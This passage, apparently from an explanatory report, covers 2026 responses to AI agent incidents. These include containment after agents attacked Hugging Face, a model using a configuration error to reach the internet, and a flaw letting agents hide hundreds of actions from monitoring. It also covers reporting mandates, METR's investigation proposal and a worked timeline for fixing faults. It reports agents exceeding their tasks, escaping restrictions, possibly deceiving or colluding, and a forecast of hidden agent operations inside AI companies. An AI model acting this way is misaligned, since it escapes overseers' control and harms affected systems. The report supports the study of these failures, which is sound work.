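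### Containing the agents

The fastest responses dealt with containment, or keeping agents inside their permitted environment whatever they try to do. In August, OpenAI quarantined the internal settings of the main model behind the attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI later said it restarted that run on August 28.

On September 20, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments so that it could fix the flaws they found. The exercise also uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used web compression tool, that attackers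 could have exploited to run their own code on other people's systems.

This was useful work, and the Brotli discovery made outsiders safer too. But stronger safeguards don't explain why agents keep testing them, and these safeguards were incomplete. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

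Other companies also focused on defence. On August 27, over 100 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a call for collective action against AI-driven cyberattacks, but made no binding commitments.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on September 29, covers both containment and detection. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI of any kind.) Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, including whether they might hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should read both sets of findings and make sure the company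 fixes the problems.

Monitoring alignment during training could bring a company closer to the cause, because the habits probably form then. But signatories can comply with the accord just by detecting a fault and blocking its effects. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalty and puts no agency in charge. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, and without an agreed standard, the company paying for an audit can make it as lenient as it likes.

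### Making companies report

On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. Officials had processed none of them, and the model hadn't compromised any of the department's systems. The next day, the White House announced that AI companies must report such incidents, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Aydogan adds that companies must also remedy the incidents, and that the announcement mentioned no penalties for failing to comply.

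This episode is evidence against the fear that people will stop reacting, because one of the mildest incidents of the year led to a firmer official order than the attack on Hugging Face did. But officials may have reacted more because the website belonged to the government than because a model had misbehaved.

The order's legal force is unclear. It came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, which suggests that no such duty exists yet. Clayton said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the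 ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). At its first meeting, the task force planned ways for laboratories to report breaches systematically, but it did not discuss new laws or regulations, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has legal powers to police unfair and deceptive business practices. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported an FTC inquiry on September 30. On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By November 4 it had taken no formal action against either company.

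An inquiry like this mainly produces disclosure, though the threat of liability could give companies a reason to look for causes themselves. Its usefulness will depend on whether it identifies the cause correctly. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed systems following their instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, clearer instructions would solve most of the problem. His account fits the fact that OpenAI had asked the agents in the July test to hack something, but it does not explain why they attacked Hugging Face, which they usually recognised was outside their task.

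The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. The task force therefore adds little to the search for a solution to agents that misbehave without anyone asking them to.

### Looking for the cause

Of the responses to the attack, METR's proposal most clearly targets the cause. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to open the worst ones to investigations that independent researchers lead or at least review in depth. The investigators would first establish what happened, including whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then ask which parts of training had reinforced the behaviour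 and whether the company's planned fix would remove it.

Investigating a serious failure requires far more access than reading logs does. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. A more thorough study would retrain the model without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

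The outside investigation of the July attack did not cover these questions about training. OpenAI examined its own training and plans to change what it rewards to try to remove a cause. But outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the cause, and they can't judge the remedy until they see how the next models behave. After the investigators' report came out, Ethan Perez, who leads the alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that "no lab has a robust solution" to these problems, as quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

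Perez then explained why he and many colleagues supported "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28 from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter is meant to give people time to repair the models and find new ways to contain and report on them, but it proposes no such measures itself. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would go much further by banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

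### Counting the months

If AI capabilities improve without a sudden jump, there will be an interval between the first visible failure and the first dangerous one, but it could be short. The early failure helps as a warning only if that interval is longer than the time people need to find the fault, understand its cause and fix it.

In an invented case, a fault first appears in agents that can work alone for one day and becomes dangerous in agents that can work alone for sixteen days, which is four doublings of task length. The developers take 12 months to fix it: four to notice the fault, three to find its cause, and five to devise a remedy, train a new model and check it.

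| Time for task length to double | Fault becomes dangerous after | Result of a 12-month correction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 months | 16 months to spare |
| 4 months | 16 months | 4 months to spare |
| 2 months | 8 months | 4 months too late |

Progress is equally smooth in all three rows. With the slowest progress, the developers have time to try again if their first remedy only hides the fault, because a second 12-month attempt finishes in month 24, with four months left. At the middle pace they have time for only one attempt, and at the fastest pace they don't have time for any.

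The responses of 2026 would affect different parts of this calculation. Prompt reporting might cut the time to notice the fault from four months to one, which would shorten the whole correction to nine months. At the fastest pace, the danger arrives in month 8, so the correction would still be a month late. A three-month pause would delay the danger to month 11, so the two measures together would leave two months to spare. The pause helps only if people spend it working on the cause and competitors stop as well. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was too short for the kind of investigation METR describes.

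Better containment gives companies more time by raising the level of ability at which the fault becomes dangerous. Suppose it holds until agents can work alone for 32 days instead of 16. That takes one more doubling, which adds seven months at the slowest pace of progress and two months at the fastest. The same engineering effort therefore gives less protection when progress is faster, and companies that rely on containment have to repeat that effort more often.

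Finding remedies may be getting faster. In the study by Chen and colleagues, automated researchers found useful remedies within two days for faults that already had good tests. If that works for commercial models, most of the time will go to noticing and understanding failures, where the evidence is less encouraging. Several of this year's incidents took months to become public, and a root-cause investigation takes weeks or months more. The remedy then has to wait for a training run that can include it, as it did with OpenAI's goblins.

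Forecasts differ on how much time is left. At the end of August, Cotra wrote that within six months, or by around the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation of their own inside an AI company. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until the beginning of February, to make its recommendations. If Cotra is right, the president will receive advice on how companies should report incidents only a few weeks before agents can set up an operation that might prevent a report. Her forecast assumes extremely rapid progress, and an agent that could do this might not try. 80,000 Hours, which is also very worried, thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within the next one to ten years. If each correction takes 12 months, developers would have time for one attempt at the near end of that range and ten at the far end.
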